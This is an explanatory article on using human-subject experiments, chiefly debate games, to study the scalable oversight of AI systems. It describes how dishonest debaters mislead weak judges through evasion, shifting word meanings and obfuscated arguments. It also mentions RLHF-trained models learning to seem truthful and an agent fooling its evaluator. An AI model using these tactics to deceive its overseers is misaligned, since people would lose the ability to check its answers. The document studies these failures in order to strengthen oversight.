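# Human-Subject Experiments as Stand-Ins for AI Alignment Problems

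## Why researchers put people in the place of AI systems

In human-subject experiments on AI alignment, people act out a method for supervising AI systems. Alignment is the task of making AI systems reliably do what people want. In a typical experiment, one or two people who know the answer to a question play the AI, another person who doesn't know it plays the supervisor, and the experimenters see whether the supervisor reaches the right answer. Researchers at OpenAI were running such experiments informally by 2018, when no AI system could argue competently in ordinary language.

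Suppose a layperson pays a physicist to answer physics questions, and pays more for answers that look better. The layperson cannot tell a correct answer from a merely plausible one, so the physicist has no reason to do the extra work of finding a correct one. In *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, a report on experiments at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues expect such a contract to produce lazy and incorrect answers. They expect the same problem with an AI system that knows more physics than any human and learns from human evaluations.

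Companies train AI systems in roughly this way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their scores, and the first model learns to produce outputs with high predicted scores. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that when raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, this teaches a model to sound truthful. The model need not intend to deceive anyone. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) notes that a system trained on human data might have no notion of truth apart from the answers people call best. As a simple example, Barnes and colleagues mention an agent in a three-dimensional simulator that learned the wrong behaviour because it looked like the right one in the flat video clip the evaluator saw.

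*Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, a 2019 talk by the AI safety organisation Ought, treats getting help from human experts and from machine experts as the same problem. In its example, someone deciding whether to have laser eye surgery consults experts who care only about the score their answers receive. The score might be money for a doctor or a reward signal for an AI system. Either way, the client has to arrange the scoring so that the experts help as much as they would if they cared about the client. If an arrangement fails to get honest help from clever people, there is some reason to expect it to fail with clever machines. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods meant to let people correctly supervise AI systems on questions those people could not answer themselves.

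### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed one such method. Two AI systems answer the same question (they may give the same answer), then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge who lacks the debaters' knowledge reads the exchange and picks one winner, following an instruction such as "reward whoever said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, and both systems are trained to win as often as they can. After training, the system can answer without a debate.

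The proposal depends on the claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A false answer needs false support somewhere, and an opponent who knows as much as the liar gains by finding it and showing it to the judge. If the claim holds, both players do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can, and training that finds the best strategy will produce honest debaters. The claim applies only to the best play, and less skilled debaters may win or lose for all sorts of reasons.

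Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks, and if Alice has no reply, she loses. A judge who stopped listening after the passport objection would have chosen wrongly. Nobody in this debate discusses beaches or the Alaskan summer, and a player who switched to Hawaii would forfeit. The debate follows a single line of argument, but its outcome is evidence about the lines the players did not pursue, much as one game between two strong Go players is evidence about which opening move was better.

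Complexity theory gives an idea of how far this could reach in principle. Replace the judge with a computer program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Alone, H can settle the questions in the class P. Let one player supply a piece of evidence x for H to check, and the reach extends to NP, the class of questions whose answers are easy to verify once someone has found them. Now add an opponent who replies with y. The first player wins on question q only if some x survives every possible reply:

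∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

Each further exchange adds another "there is" and another "for all". When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the game covers PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle a question too hard to work out alone. Alice states how many primes lie below a very large number and how many of those are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and they repeat the process until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. For a hundred-digit number, this takes about 330 halvings. The judge only has to add, subtract and check whether one number is prime, and will catch a false total as long as Bob picks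 a half with a wrong count each time.

The players in the theorem have unlimited computing power, and the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues offer the theorem as an analogy and treat whether debate works with human judges as an empirical question.

### Strong judges and weak judges

A human judge in a debate may refuse correction because people are prone to belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. If one debater, Alice, opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, the other debater, Bob, may have a refutation that depends on premises both debaters accept but the judge does not.

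Irving and Askell therefore guess that debate amplifies a judge's strengths and weaknesses. A good judge can follow reasoning they could not have produced, check facts they would not have known to look for, and drop a bias once somebody points it out, so debate takes them well beyond their unaided ability. But if a judge welcomes whatever flatters a prejudice, the best strategy is to feed that prejudice, and training will lead the debaters to it. If they are right, debate works for judges above some threshold of ability and fails for those below it.

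They call this an intuition and say it could be wrong, because there might be a very wide middle region, or because the threshold might vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them. They did not know which side of the threshold people are on. Recent evidence supports the worry about biases. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that rhetoric designed to exploit known biases moved human judges of AI debates towards whichever side used it, whether that side was right or wrong.

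If there is a threshold, experimenters could at least try to help judges reach it, since judges can improve. Irving and Askell hope to find or train "superjudges", following the example of forecasting research. Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project found amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals, and brief training in probability still helped forecasters a year or two later. Experimenters could also use groups of judges, but this is risky. By Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority vote is much more accurate than the individual judges if each is slightly good at judging, but less accurate than they are if each is slightly bad.

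### People in the debaters' seats

In 2019, AI systems were far from able to debate in natural language, so researchers had tested debate only on toy tasks. They could not yet use AI debaters to learn whether people are good enough judges. Irving and Askell proposed using people as the debaters, learning from them how best to run a debate, and applying the lessons once AI systems were capable enough.

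Irving and Askell describe human-only debate, in which people act as both debaters and judge and no AI system is involved, as a variant of the "Wizard of Oz" technique from human-computer interaction. In a Wizard of Oz study, the participant uses what looks like a working computer system while a hidden person supplies its responses. This lets designers see how people would behave with a machine before anyone has built it. In Irving and Askell's version, however, the judge knows that the debaters are human. Running such a debate takes no knowledge of machine learning, and they addressed their paper to psychologists, economists, political scientists and others who know how to design studies of people.

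Researchers studying debate wanted to know whether the *winning* strategy for a given task and judge is honest. If they picked debaters at random, honesty might win every time only because none of the debaters had practised lying. Debaters therefore need training and competition, and even then a better liar may exist.

The experimenters also depart from the original game by assigning roles to the debaters. The honest debater defends the correct answer, and the dishonest debater tries to convince the judge of a wrong one. In the game Irving and colleagues designed, nobody has to lie, and both players may defend the same answer. Under those rules, human debaters might both tell the truth simply because they prefer to, and the experiment would not show whether a liar could win. If the honest debater can beat every liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a system that learned to play optimally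 would be honest.

Barnes and colleagues call their expert debaters "stand-ins for highly capable ML systems". They would consider a debate format a candidate for training AI systems if it held up against the hardest questions and the most devious human liars. If they found a question on which a dishonest strategy reliably wins, they would take it as a warning that evaluators may misjudge the work of superhuman systems. Irving and Askell would trust a negative result more than a positive one, because they expect alignment to get harder as AI systems become more capable. Their main worry was that a scheme might pass an experiment and later fail with real AI. They also trust comparisons, such as one format beating another, more than absolute success rates.

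The 2019 reason for using human debaters no longer applies to ordinary debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5, a commercial language model, argue both sides before human judges. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a narrower version of the reason. It says that researchers should test new oversight protocols in practice, and can use human participants where language models cannot yet carry out a protocol. One of its examples is a recent, more elaborate form of debate that so far exists only in theory.

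### What the experimenters have to arrange

Debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody can look up, but on such questions nobody can measure whether it worked. Experimenters therefore choose questions that they can answer and the judge cannot. The correct answer, which they know independently of the debate, is called the ground truth, and judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge chooses it. Irving and Askell list a known ground truth among nine criteria for a good task. Another criterion is that the debaters must know more than the judge, because otherwise experimenters could ask the judge directly.

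It is hard to find people who think better than a judge by as much as a superhuman AI would. Researchers therefore usually replace "thinks better" with "knows more", as Irving and colleagues put it. They create a knowledge gap by giving the experts information, typically a text, that the judge does not see. Ought let its experts read an encyclopedia article on Project Habakkuk, a British wartime plan for an aircraft carrier made of ice and wood pulp, and asked a judge who had never heard of the plan whether the ship could have worked. Michael and colleagues used science fiction stories, because nobody can guess their plots from general knowledge.

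A skill gap is a difference in training or reasoning ability, and showing the judge the information does not remove it. Barnes and colleagues took their questions from a book of physics puzzles. In one puzzle, a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts, and the judge has to decide whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same. The judge can read the whole question and still be unable to work out the answer.

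Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns its skill, which hiding a text from the judge does not imitate well. In a long enough debate over a hidden story, the debaters would quote the whole story, and the judge would then have the same information they do. Michael and colleagues therefore limited how much the debaters could quote per turn and lowered the judge's score for every extra round. They also say it is unclear how their results would carry over to differences in reasoning or persuasion. Carro and colleagues hid nothing and relied on their debater model having more information than laypeople about ten little-known scientific and technological developments.

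Judge accuracy also needs a baseline. The most common is consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced. The judge questions a single expert, the consultant, who argues for an answer that is wrong half the time, and then decides whether to believe it. A judge who always or never believes the consultant scores 50%, so any accuracy above that comes from telling good advice from bad. If judges are more accurate with debate than with consultancy, the gain comes from adding an opposing expert.

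Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, where a non-expert also deals with a single expert who may be unreliable. But a dishonest consultant misleads on purpose, while a model trained on approval may mislead only as a by-product of that training. Such a model may well be right more than half the time. Consultants argue for the correct answer exactly half the time, so that the judge starts with the same even odds as in a debate between two answers.

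### Who plays whom

In human-only debates, people play every role. Michael and colleagues recruited mostly from New York University's debate team, while Barnes and colleagues mostly took part themselves, along with some hired debaters.

Once language models could argue reasonably well, researchers had them debate in place of people but kept the human judge. Khan and colleagues (2024) did this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, and *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) extended the setup to judges who already had views on the topic. Michael and colleagues also ran some of their sessions with GPT-4 in place of the human experts.

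In other experiments, a person gets advice from one AI system, with no opposing debater, and has to decide how far to trust it. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), some participants have only the adviser, while others also get a measure intended to help them judge the advice.

Models can also fill every role. In 2018, Irving and colleagues ran a small version in which two programs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier that saw only those pixels. Given six random pixels, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the two programs chose the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, the classifier picked the true digit 88.9% of the time. The two figures are not quite comparable, since the classifier chose between two digits in the debate instead of ten. Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak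 LLMs judging strong LLMs*, later did the same with language models, using Gemini Pro 1.5 as the debater and weaker models as judges.

In every setup with a human judge, the non-expert judge stands in for a future overseer of a system that knows more than they do. When models play all the parts, a weaker model stands in for the overseer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) warns that the judge and the model it supervises have similar architectures and training data, and that the gap between a person and a superhuman AI may cause different kinds of failures.

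## Informal debates among researchers, and the rules they led to

When OpenAI researchers proposed debate in May 2018, they also put up a website where three people could play a small version of it. The two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and the judge sees a blank frame. One debater must argue for the animal in the photograph, and the other must lie. Both may say anything to the judge and draw rectangles in the frame to show what they mean. Each may also reveal one pixel of the photograph per game, and these pixels are the only information the judge can be sure is true.

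Irving and colleagues explain that showing the judge only one pixel hardly limits a debate over whether an image shows a cat or a dog. Suppose Alice says that a certain pixel is green. If it isn't, Bob can reveal it and win. If he doesn't reveal it, he effectively concedes that it is green. Alice can establish the colours of many pixels this way without revealing any, as long as the judge understands why Bob's silence counts as a concession.

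In their example, Alice honestly says that the photograph shows a cat and that the centre of a small rectangle is its green eye. Bob has to defend "dog", so he can't admit that the green is an eye. He says the dog is playing in grass and the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that a blade of grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each lie commits Bob to more claims about the surrounding pixels, until the two disagree about one pixel that he can't explain, and Alice reveals it.

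When people at OpenAI played the game informally, the honest debater usually won, though they published no tally. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives a reason to doubt that this would carry over to AI systems. A judge can ruin the game by giving each player fifteen seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible, because people find it much easier to describe a real dog quickly than to invent a cat. Irving and colleagues usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar, but some of the honest wins may still have come from signs of lying that an AI system might not give.

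### Two debates about computer science

The researchers also tried debates between experts in theoretical computer science, with laypeople as judges. One question was whether two classes of problems, P and BPP, are probably equal. P contains the yes-or-no problems that a fast program can solve. BPP contains those that a fast program using random coin flips can answer correctly comfortably more than half the time. If the two classes are equal, coin flips don't let fast programs solve any additional problems. The debaters could point to a snippet of a definition on Wikipedia, but not to a page that answered the question.

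To hide tells, the researchers wrote out a full transcript with very little input from the layperson in the room, then showed it to several others. Even the layperson who had been in the room believed the liar, because of a misunderstanding about the question. The honest debater could easily have corrected the mistake, but didn't know what this judge was thinking because the attempt to hide tells had limited the judge's input. In the theory of debate, by contrast, the players can work out how the judge will respond to any argument.

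In the next debate, the judge could ask questions throughout. The topic was how fast a quantum computer can solve satisfiability problems. The task in such a problem is to find out whether any setting of a logical circuit's N true-or-false inputs makes its output true. Trying every setting takes up to 2^N checks. The honest debater, Blue, said that a quantum computer would probably still need about 2^(cN) steps, with c between 1/10 and 1/2. The dishonest debater, Red, said it would need only roughly N² steps. With a hundred inputs, N² is ten thousand, while 2^(N/2) is about a quadrillion. Nobody has proved which answer is right, but both debaters privately believed Blue's.

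Each debater could cite one sentence from Wikipedia, and the whole debate could be up to 3,000 words long. Debaters couldn't take back moves, mostly because an earlier debate that allowed it had lasted many hours.

Red claimed that Shor's algorithm, which actually factors large numbers, solves satisfiability quickly. Blue offered to discuss a proof that rules out any fast quantum method that tests inputs without looking inside the circuit. The judge preferred to hear about the algorithm, so Red described a process in which the computer's state drifts towards the solution. Blue objected, but admitted that identifying the exact error would require a calculation neither debater had done. Blue then asked for the precise operation as a matrix. Red said the matrix was too large to write down, and eventually explained in words that at each step, one state's amplitude falls and another's rises by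 the same amount.

Blue could refute this description. Every possible state of a quantum system has an amplitude, and the square of the amplitude's size is the probability of finding the system in that state. If two states have amplitudes of 0.6 and 0.8, the squares are 0.36 and 0.64, which add up to 1, as probabilities must. Moving 0.1 from the larger amplitude to the smaller makes both 0.7, and the squares then add up to only 0.98. Blue used the Wikipedia citation to support the rule that probabilities always sum to 1, and showed that Red's operation breaks it. Red answered that a measurement after each step would restore the total. Blue replied that the laws of physics have to hold before the measurement too, and the debate then reached its limit.

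Every judge picked Blue, including several people who only read the transcript. Irving and Askell present the debate as an illustration and warn readers not to treat it as real data. The later judges could read the first judge's questions, some of them openly sceptical of Red. The question also differed from the one in the debate about P and BPP, so letting the judge speak may not have caused the change in outcome. But that earlier debate had exposed a specific fault, which the new rule addressed. The later physics debates followed the same pattern on a larger scale.

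### Physics puzzles and a target of 90%

In the second half of 2019, Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving set out to find debate rules that would reliably favour honesty. They first planned a fairly conventional experiment. Two debaters would take turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, and many workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, would read the transcripts and choose an answer. The researchers would then compare the workers' accuracy after reading a debate with their accuracy before reading anything and their accuracy after reading one explanation of either the correct or an incorrect answer.

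The researchers gave this up for several reasons. The workers rushed, even when they had been screened for ability. The researchers also suspected that judges and debaters needed to interact more. They switched to very smart, motivated judges who could talk to the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but the debates still didn't work reliably. Measuring precisely how much the format beat a baseline would not have helped to fix it.

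Barnes and colleagues therefore set a demanding target. Judges should identify the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide, and everyone involved should feel that the dishonest side was at a fundamental disadvantage. The team could check this much faster than they could run a statistical comparison. They held some debates, and if the dishonest debater got away with a trick, they described it as precisely as possible, changed the rules to prevent it and debated again. If the rules seemed to work, the team would try harder to break them, with more debates, harder questions or a bounty for anyone who found a winning lie.

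The team used puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*, which require careful understanding but little mathematics. They had also tried questions about a text that only the debaters could read in full, but preferred physics partly because its concepts were unfamiliar and confusing to the judge. Good questions were hard to find. The debaters had to be sure of the answer and know why it was right, but attentive judges had to get it wrong often, and there could be no single argument that settled the question. A question about slinkies failed because no debater could find a compelling explanation for what everyone could see the toy do on video. For several other questions, the team tried to build a dishonest case and found a reasonable argument that the "wrong" answer was right.

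The researchers later went back to using crowd workers as judges, with stricter screening. In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano accepted only judges who answered all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. This excluded people who weren't paying attention and people who knew too much physics. Debaters could also ask a separate person, who did not see the debate or know the answer, about a puzzle's wording.

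Work of this kind can show that a failure exists, but not how often it would happen with other debaters, judges or questions. If a liar escapes by shifting the meaning of a word and a careful judge doesn't notice, that one debate proves the rules permit the escape. But the researchers picked confusing questions, went looking for tricks and did much of the debating themselves, so a failure rate from their sessions would not have described debates in general. They also published no success rates for any version of the rules, so the size of each improvement is unknown. Barnes told Daniel Filan in a 2021 podcast interview that "experiments" was "a slightly strong word" for what they had been doing.

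### Evasion and misleading frames

Debate is supposed to narrow in on the flawed part of the liar's argument until the judge has only a small question to decide. In the free-text debates, the liar often prevented this. In one debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice were unevenly dense. To avoid answering, the liar asked what "density varying" meant and added a question of their own. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had dealt with. In many debates, the two debaters ended up repeating the most appealing part of their case.

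A more attentive judge could not fully solve this. As Barnes explained to Filan, if two physicists each say the other has made a mistake, a listener who doesn't understand the problem cannot tell which alleged mistake to pursue. Because the debaters can tell, the new rules let them direct the discussion, and kept the debate on a disputed point once it had turned there.

In each round of the structured format, both debaters write an argument at the same time. Each argument contains two to four claims and is at most 250 characters long. Both debaters then write objections to the other's argument, and each decides which of the objections against them to concede and which to challenge. One challenged objection becomes the whole subject of the next round. This step is called recursion because it applies the same procedure to a smaller question. When nobody challenges any objection, or the debate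 reaches a fixed depth, the judge decides who won the last round, and that settles the whole debate.

Barnes and colleagues illustrate the format with the false claim that there are nine primes up to 20 (there are eight). The liar supports this by claiming there are five primes up to 10, and the honest debater objects that there are four. In the next round, the liar says that two of the five lie between 5 and 10, and the honest debater says only one does. The judge then has to count the primes in a very short list. When the team tested the rules, they let the liar choose which objection to pursue, so that success would not depend on a lucky choice.

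The judge must also assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads. The judge can then treat anything both debaters accept as true and rule against anyone caught in a lie, which is much easier than weighing two whole cases. Barnes and colleagues admit that the assumption may be false, but argue that if an honest debater beats every dishonest one under this rule, then the best strategy is honest. They are less sure that training would find that strategy, because two AI systems that both start out lying might get no reward for lying a little less, and so might never learn to be honest.

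The dishonest debater could also mislead without making a false claim, often by dividing a physics problem up in the wrong way and then making true claims that, within that division, pointed to the wrong answer. If the dishonest debater presented this framework well, the honest debater tended to do worse when they could only attack it than when they made a positive case of their own. This is one reason both debaters write at the same time and each must offer an argument as well as objections.

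Recursion makes the problem worse in one respect, because if every claim is true, the honest debater has no false claim to select for the next round. Barnes and Christiano solved this by adding a question to each round about which answer is better, given everything both sides have said in that round. The honest debater can choose that question for the next round and argue about the framing itself. They also stopped asking judges whether claims were true and had them compare two answers to the same question instead, since some sentences are neither clearly true nor clearly false. One example is "The King of France is bald," because France has no king.

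### Words that change their meaning

Narrowing the debate to one short claim made it easier for liars to exploit ambiguity. The liar says that X is true and that X implies the answer, but X is true only on a weak reading that implies nothing useful, and implies the answer only on a strong reading that is false. The liar waits to see whether the honest debater attacks the truth of X or the implication, then chooses the reading that makes the attacked part correct. In the prime-counting debate, the liar can do this with the phrase "between 5 and 10". If the range includes 5, it does contain two primes, but 5 has already been counted in the lower half.

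The puzzle about the melting ice cube with an air bubble in it shows how this works in physics. The water level stays the same, because floating ice pushes aside its own weight in water, and the meltwater weighs as much as the ice did and exactly fills that space. (The air weighs almost nothing.)

Suppose Bob has to argue that the water level rises. He could adapt a debater's argument about an iceberg and say that when the air escapes, the ice sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water rises. Say the ice weighs 900 grams and 100 cubic centimetres of the bubble are below the waterline. The floating cube first displaces 900 cubic centimetres of water, 800 with ice and 100 with air. Once the air escapes and water fills the hollow, the ice settles until 900 cubic centimetres of it are under water. If "its displacement" refers to the ice alone, it has increased from 800 to 900 without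 raising the water level. An increase in the displacement of ice and air together would raise the level, but that total has stayed at 900.

Alice, the honest debater, sees the trick but has trouble exposing it. If she objects that the displacement doesn't increase, Bob says he meant the ice. If she objects that the water needn't rise, he says he meant the ice and the air. She could explain both readings to the judge, but she has only 250 characters and the judge has just learned the concept. Barnes and colleagues found that such explanations might sometimes succeed but did not work reliably.

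They fixed this by adding cross-examination, which lets Alice ask a question of up to 200 characters to a copy of Bob from the moment he finished writing his argument, and quote the answer to the judge. She asks whether "its displacement" covers the ice and the air below the waterline or only the ice. The copy doesn't know which of the two claims she is about to attack, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. If it answers "only the ice", she objects to the step from displacement to water level. If it answers "both", she objects to the claim that the displacement increases, because the air escapes instead of sinking. She can ask about ten times and choose which answer to show, so a copy that answers at random will soon contradict itself. If it refuses to answer, she can rephrase the question and show the judge that Bob is being evasive.

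If the copy says "only the ice", Alice's objection becomes the topic of the next round, with Bob's answer quoted beside it. The judge then only has to decide whether having more ice under water must mean that more water is pushed aside in total, and no longer has to work out what happens when the cube melts.

Barnes first wanted debaters to write down in advance every claim they might need, so that they couldn't change their story. She told Filan that this was hopeless, because an opponent could always steer the debate towards something missing from the list. Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory, suggested questioning an earlier version of the debater instead. Its answers serve the same purpose as the list, without anyone having to write the list out.

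The game with handwritten digits provides some numerical evidence that early commitment matters. In six-pixel games, the honest program won 88.9% of the time when the dishonest program had to name its false digit before either program revealed a pixel, and 74.4% when the dishonest program could wait to see which false digit the pixels came to resemble. With four pixels, the figures were 85.2% and 59.7%. The dishonest program could pick any false digit in both versions, so the gap comes from its ability to change the lie during the game. But committing to a digit is much simpler than committing to an argument about physics.

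Cross-examination also extends what debate could settle in theory, from PSPACE to a class called NEXP. A question belongs to NEXP if every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time. The proof may be exponentially long, too long for any debater to show a judge.

The extra power matters for a computation that runs for an enormous number of steps and, at each step, holds more data than would fit in the debate transcript. If Bob claims a false final result, Alice could try to halve the computation repeatedly, as in the earlier example of counting primes, but Bob can only describe the state at the midpoint vaguely. Many exact states fit his description. Some follow correctly from the start and others lead to Bob's result, but none does both. Whichever half Alice challenges, Bob can choose a state that makes that half look right.

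Cross-examination lets Alice ask a copy of Bob, made at the start of the debate, for any single digit of the data at any step. Because the copy doesn't know what Bob has said since, its answers form a complete record of the computation, fixed in advance. Alice uses this record to find two consecutive steps that are inconsistent, and the judge only needs to check the few digits involved. If Bob now claims different digits, she questions the copy about them and shows the judge the contradiction.

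This proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that Alice can predict what Bob's copies will answer. For real debaters, Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination seemed promising in several practical cases, but they thought some mix of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat it. They also worried about training AI systems this way. A debater does best if its copies can coordinate with each other and its opponent can't predict them, but the opponent is also a copy, so they suspected that the game has no stable solution that training could reach.

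### Copying a person

Nobody can save a copy of a human debater, so the researchers needed rules that gave people roughly the same incentives. One rule was good-faith backtracking. If Bob answers a cross-examination question in a way Alice didn't expect, the debate returns to the round the question was about. Bob commits to his answer, and Alice may choose different moves. When a debate runs to the end without backtracking, each side has correctly predicted all the answers it wanted to use, as if both had committed to them in advance. But a debater who is about to lose could keep backtracking forever, so the method relies on people not abusing it.

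Barnes and colleagues also designed a version with teams of two. Alice and Bob debate while their partners wait outside. Both debaters also write notes, hidden from the judge, explaining what they mean. If Alice suspects that Bob has adjusted an answer to suit the moment, she can challenge it. Bob's partner then reads the debate and the notes only up to the point the question was about, and answers the same question. Alice's partner then reads everything, along with both answers, and guesses which one came from Bob's partner. Alice's team wins if the guess is right.

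Bob's partner stands in for the copy, since neither knows how the debate continued. If Bob has kept his original meaning and written clear notes, his answer and his partner's should look alike, and Alice's partner can do no better than chance at telling them apart. If Bob has changed his meaning, his answer should fit the later debate suspiciously well.

The team had not tested this version when they described it, and a reader of their writeup soon pointed out a flaw. A coin toss wins half the time, so a debater whose chances have dropped below half should make a challenge even if the opponent has done nothing wrong. The version that Barnes and Christiano describe a year later replaces the guessing game by having the teammate read the debate up to the original statement and answer the cross-examination questions directly. Debaters therefore still have a reason to leave their teammates clear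 notes.

### Looping and false confidence

Someone also has to decide which disagreement the next round covers. If the rules pick one debater at random to choose, the liar can return to the same question whenever they are picked, and the debate may never reach anything the judge can understand. A liar who can't win may be happy with this, because a method that mostly produces draws is useless to the person who wanted an answer.

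Barnes and Christiano made debaters give up a small part of their score for the right to choose. If neither wants to, the debate ends, and if both do, one is picked at random. Suppose a win is worth 1 point and each choice takes away 0.05. An honest debater who needs four choices to reach the liar's mistake gives up 0.2 points and wins 1. A liar can give up points as often as they like, but the honest argument contains no mistake that would let them win those points back. The honest debater must still know where the liar's mistake is.

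Debates about uncertain claims needed a different scoring method. Honest experts often have to say "probably", and a liar can beat them by sounding more certain. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98%, and the liar says 99.99%. When the claim turns out to be true, which happens 98 times in 100, the liar's answer looks better, so scoring debaters only on whether they win rewards exaggeration.

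The remedy is a proper scoring rule, a way of awarding points under which people do best on average by stating the probability they believe. One such rule awards each debater the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. The liar gains about 0.02 points on the honest debater when the claim is true, but falls about 5.3 points behind when it is false, having given that outcome only one chance in ten thousand. On average, the honest debater finishes about 0.09 points ahead per question. Barnes and Christiano therefore wanted AI debaters to maximise their expected score, not their number of wins.

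The score also has to reflect how claims depend on one another. An honest debater may know that at least one of two claims the liar made is false, but not which one. Giving each a 50% chance of being true, as if they were unrelated, would leave a 25% chance that both are true. The final rules therefore let the debater say that the first claim has a 50% chance of being true, and that the second has no chance if the first is true. This accurately describes what the honest debater knows, but it doesn't tell the judge which claim is wrong. Barnes and Christiano found that liars could build long arguments out of this kind of uncertainty, and they had no rule to prevent this.

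## Arguments whose errors nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano described what they called obfuscated arguments. Both debaters know that the conclusion of such an argument is false, so at least one step must be wrong, but neither can find the error because each step looks fine when they examine it. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a liar could build such an argument for every physics puzzle they were studying.

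Irving and others had warned years earlier that playing a debate perfectly might take more computation than any debater has. The human debates showed that people can often create such debates on purpose, in ordinary language, and that the resulting arguments are hard to tell from honest ones.

### How to build one

The liar starts with an answer to defend and looks for a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The claim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer. The liar then argues that the claim is true and that the answer follows from it, and defends each of these two points in the same way. After enough repetitions, the liar has either arrived at true claims or collected so many false ones that the debate allows them to assume that a false answer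 is easy to defend.

Barnes and Christiano also give a version in formal logic. Suppose F is false, and A is a statement that neither debater can check, for example that a certain very distant digit of pi is even. The liar claims:

1. A
2. If A, then F

An "if ... then" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part false. Since F is false, exactly one of the liar's claims is false, but neither debater knows which. It is claim 2 if A is true and claim 1 if A is false. To defend A, the liar picks another uncheckable statement, B, and claims "if B, then A". The liar also claims that if this "if ... then" statement is true, then so is A. When A is true, both of these new claims are true. When A is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on B. The liar splits claim 2 in the same way, using a statement C.

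There are now four claims, and each has a 25% chance of being the false one. Each further round doubles the number of claims, but still only one is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and the honest debater can say only that any given claim is 99.9% likely to be true.

A more concrete example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The question is whether it has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater can say yes without knowing the factors, because a quick test shows that the number isn't prime. To prove that the test works, the debater claims that a certain lemma is true and that it implies the test is always right about such numbers. The liar picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but if the liar chooses X well, both look equally doubtful.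 An honest debater who always knew which claim to attack could find a factor in about a thousand rounds by repeatedly narrowing the range, but no known method can factor such a number in a reasonable time.

In the earlier prime-counting example, Bob could always tell which half of Alice's count was wrong, but only because the theory gave him unlimited computing power. Here the honest debater can say only that one of the two claims must be false, and the liar can say the same about the honest proof.

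Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a debate. The honest debater could probably convince the judge that checking the proof is much easier than factoring the number. If nobody finds a mistake in the proof, that is evidence that it has none, whereas nobody would expect the debaters to find a factor even if there is one. Barnes and Christiano use the example because it is simple, and say their physics arguments are harder to tell apart.

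Barnes and Christiano wrote out such arguments as trees for puzzles about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. One tree has the liar's answer, "It speeds up," at the top and two smaller questions below it. The liar answers yes to both, and together those answers are supposed to imply the top one. Each smaller question rests on further questions, and so on down the tree. The argument fails if some answer doesn't follow from the answers below it, or if one of the liar's answers is obviously worse than the honest one. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the flaw except to look at every question, and at the early branches they couldn't tell which half contained it. A reader noticed that in the tree about the ball, the honest debater had doubted every part equally, as someone would who knew only that the conclusion was false.

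The same reader asked whether other experts could find the flaws. Barnes and Christiano had not tested this systematically and published no count of debates lost this way, so a better physicist might have found the flaws in some of the argument trees. They were less sure that the tactic mattered in free-text debates, where a liar has many other tricks.

### Why the judge can't tell

But an honest debate can look the same to the judge. Suppose an honest debater defends a long argument that is entirely correct, and the liar says it contains a mistake that they can't find. The judge again sees a complicated argument, one debater who thinks a mistake is unlikely, and another who thinks there must be one somewhere.

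Checking a few steps hardly helps. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is bad, ten random checks will find it 1% of the time. A judge who starts out 50% confident that the argument is correct, and finds nothing wrong in ten steps, should then be about 50.3% confident. The judge would need 500 checks for an even chance of finding the bad step. Barnes and Christiano point out that if there is time for that many checks, there is little need for a debate. Both sides could write out their whole argument, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could go through it.

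Even a judge who checks every step may not be sure of the conclusion. If an argument has 70 independent steps and each is 99% certain, the chance that all of them are correct is only about half (0.99^70 ≈ 0.49). Honest arguments about the physics puzzles could easily reach this length. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two of them, and each had around 30 questions with less than half of the tree filled in.

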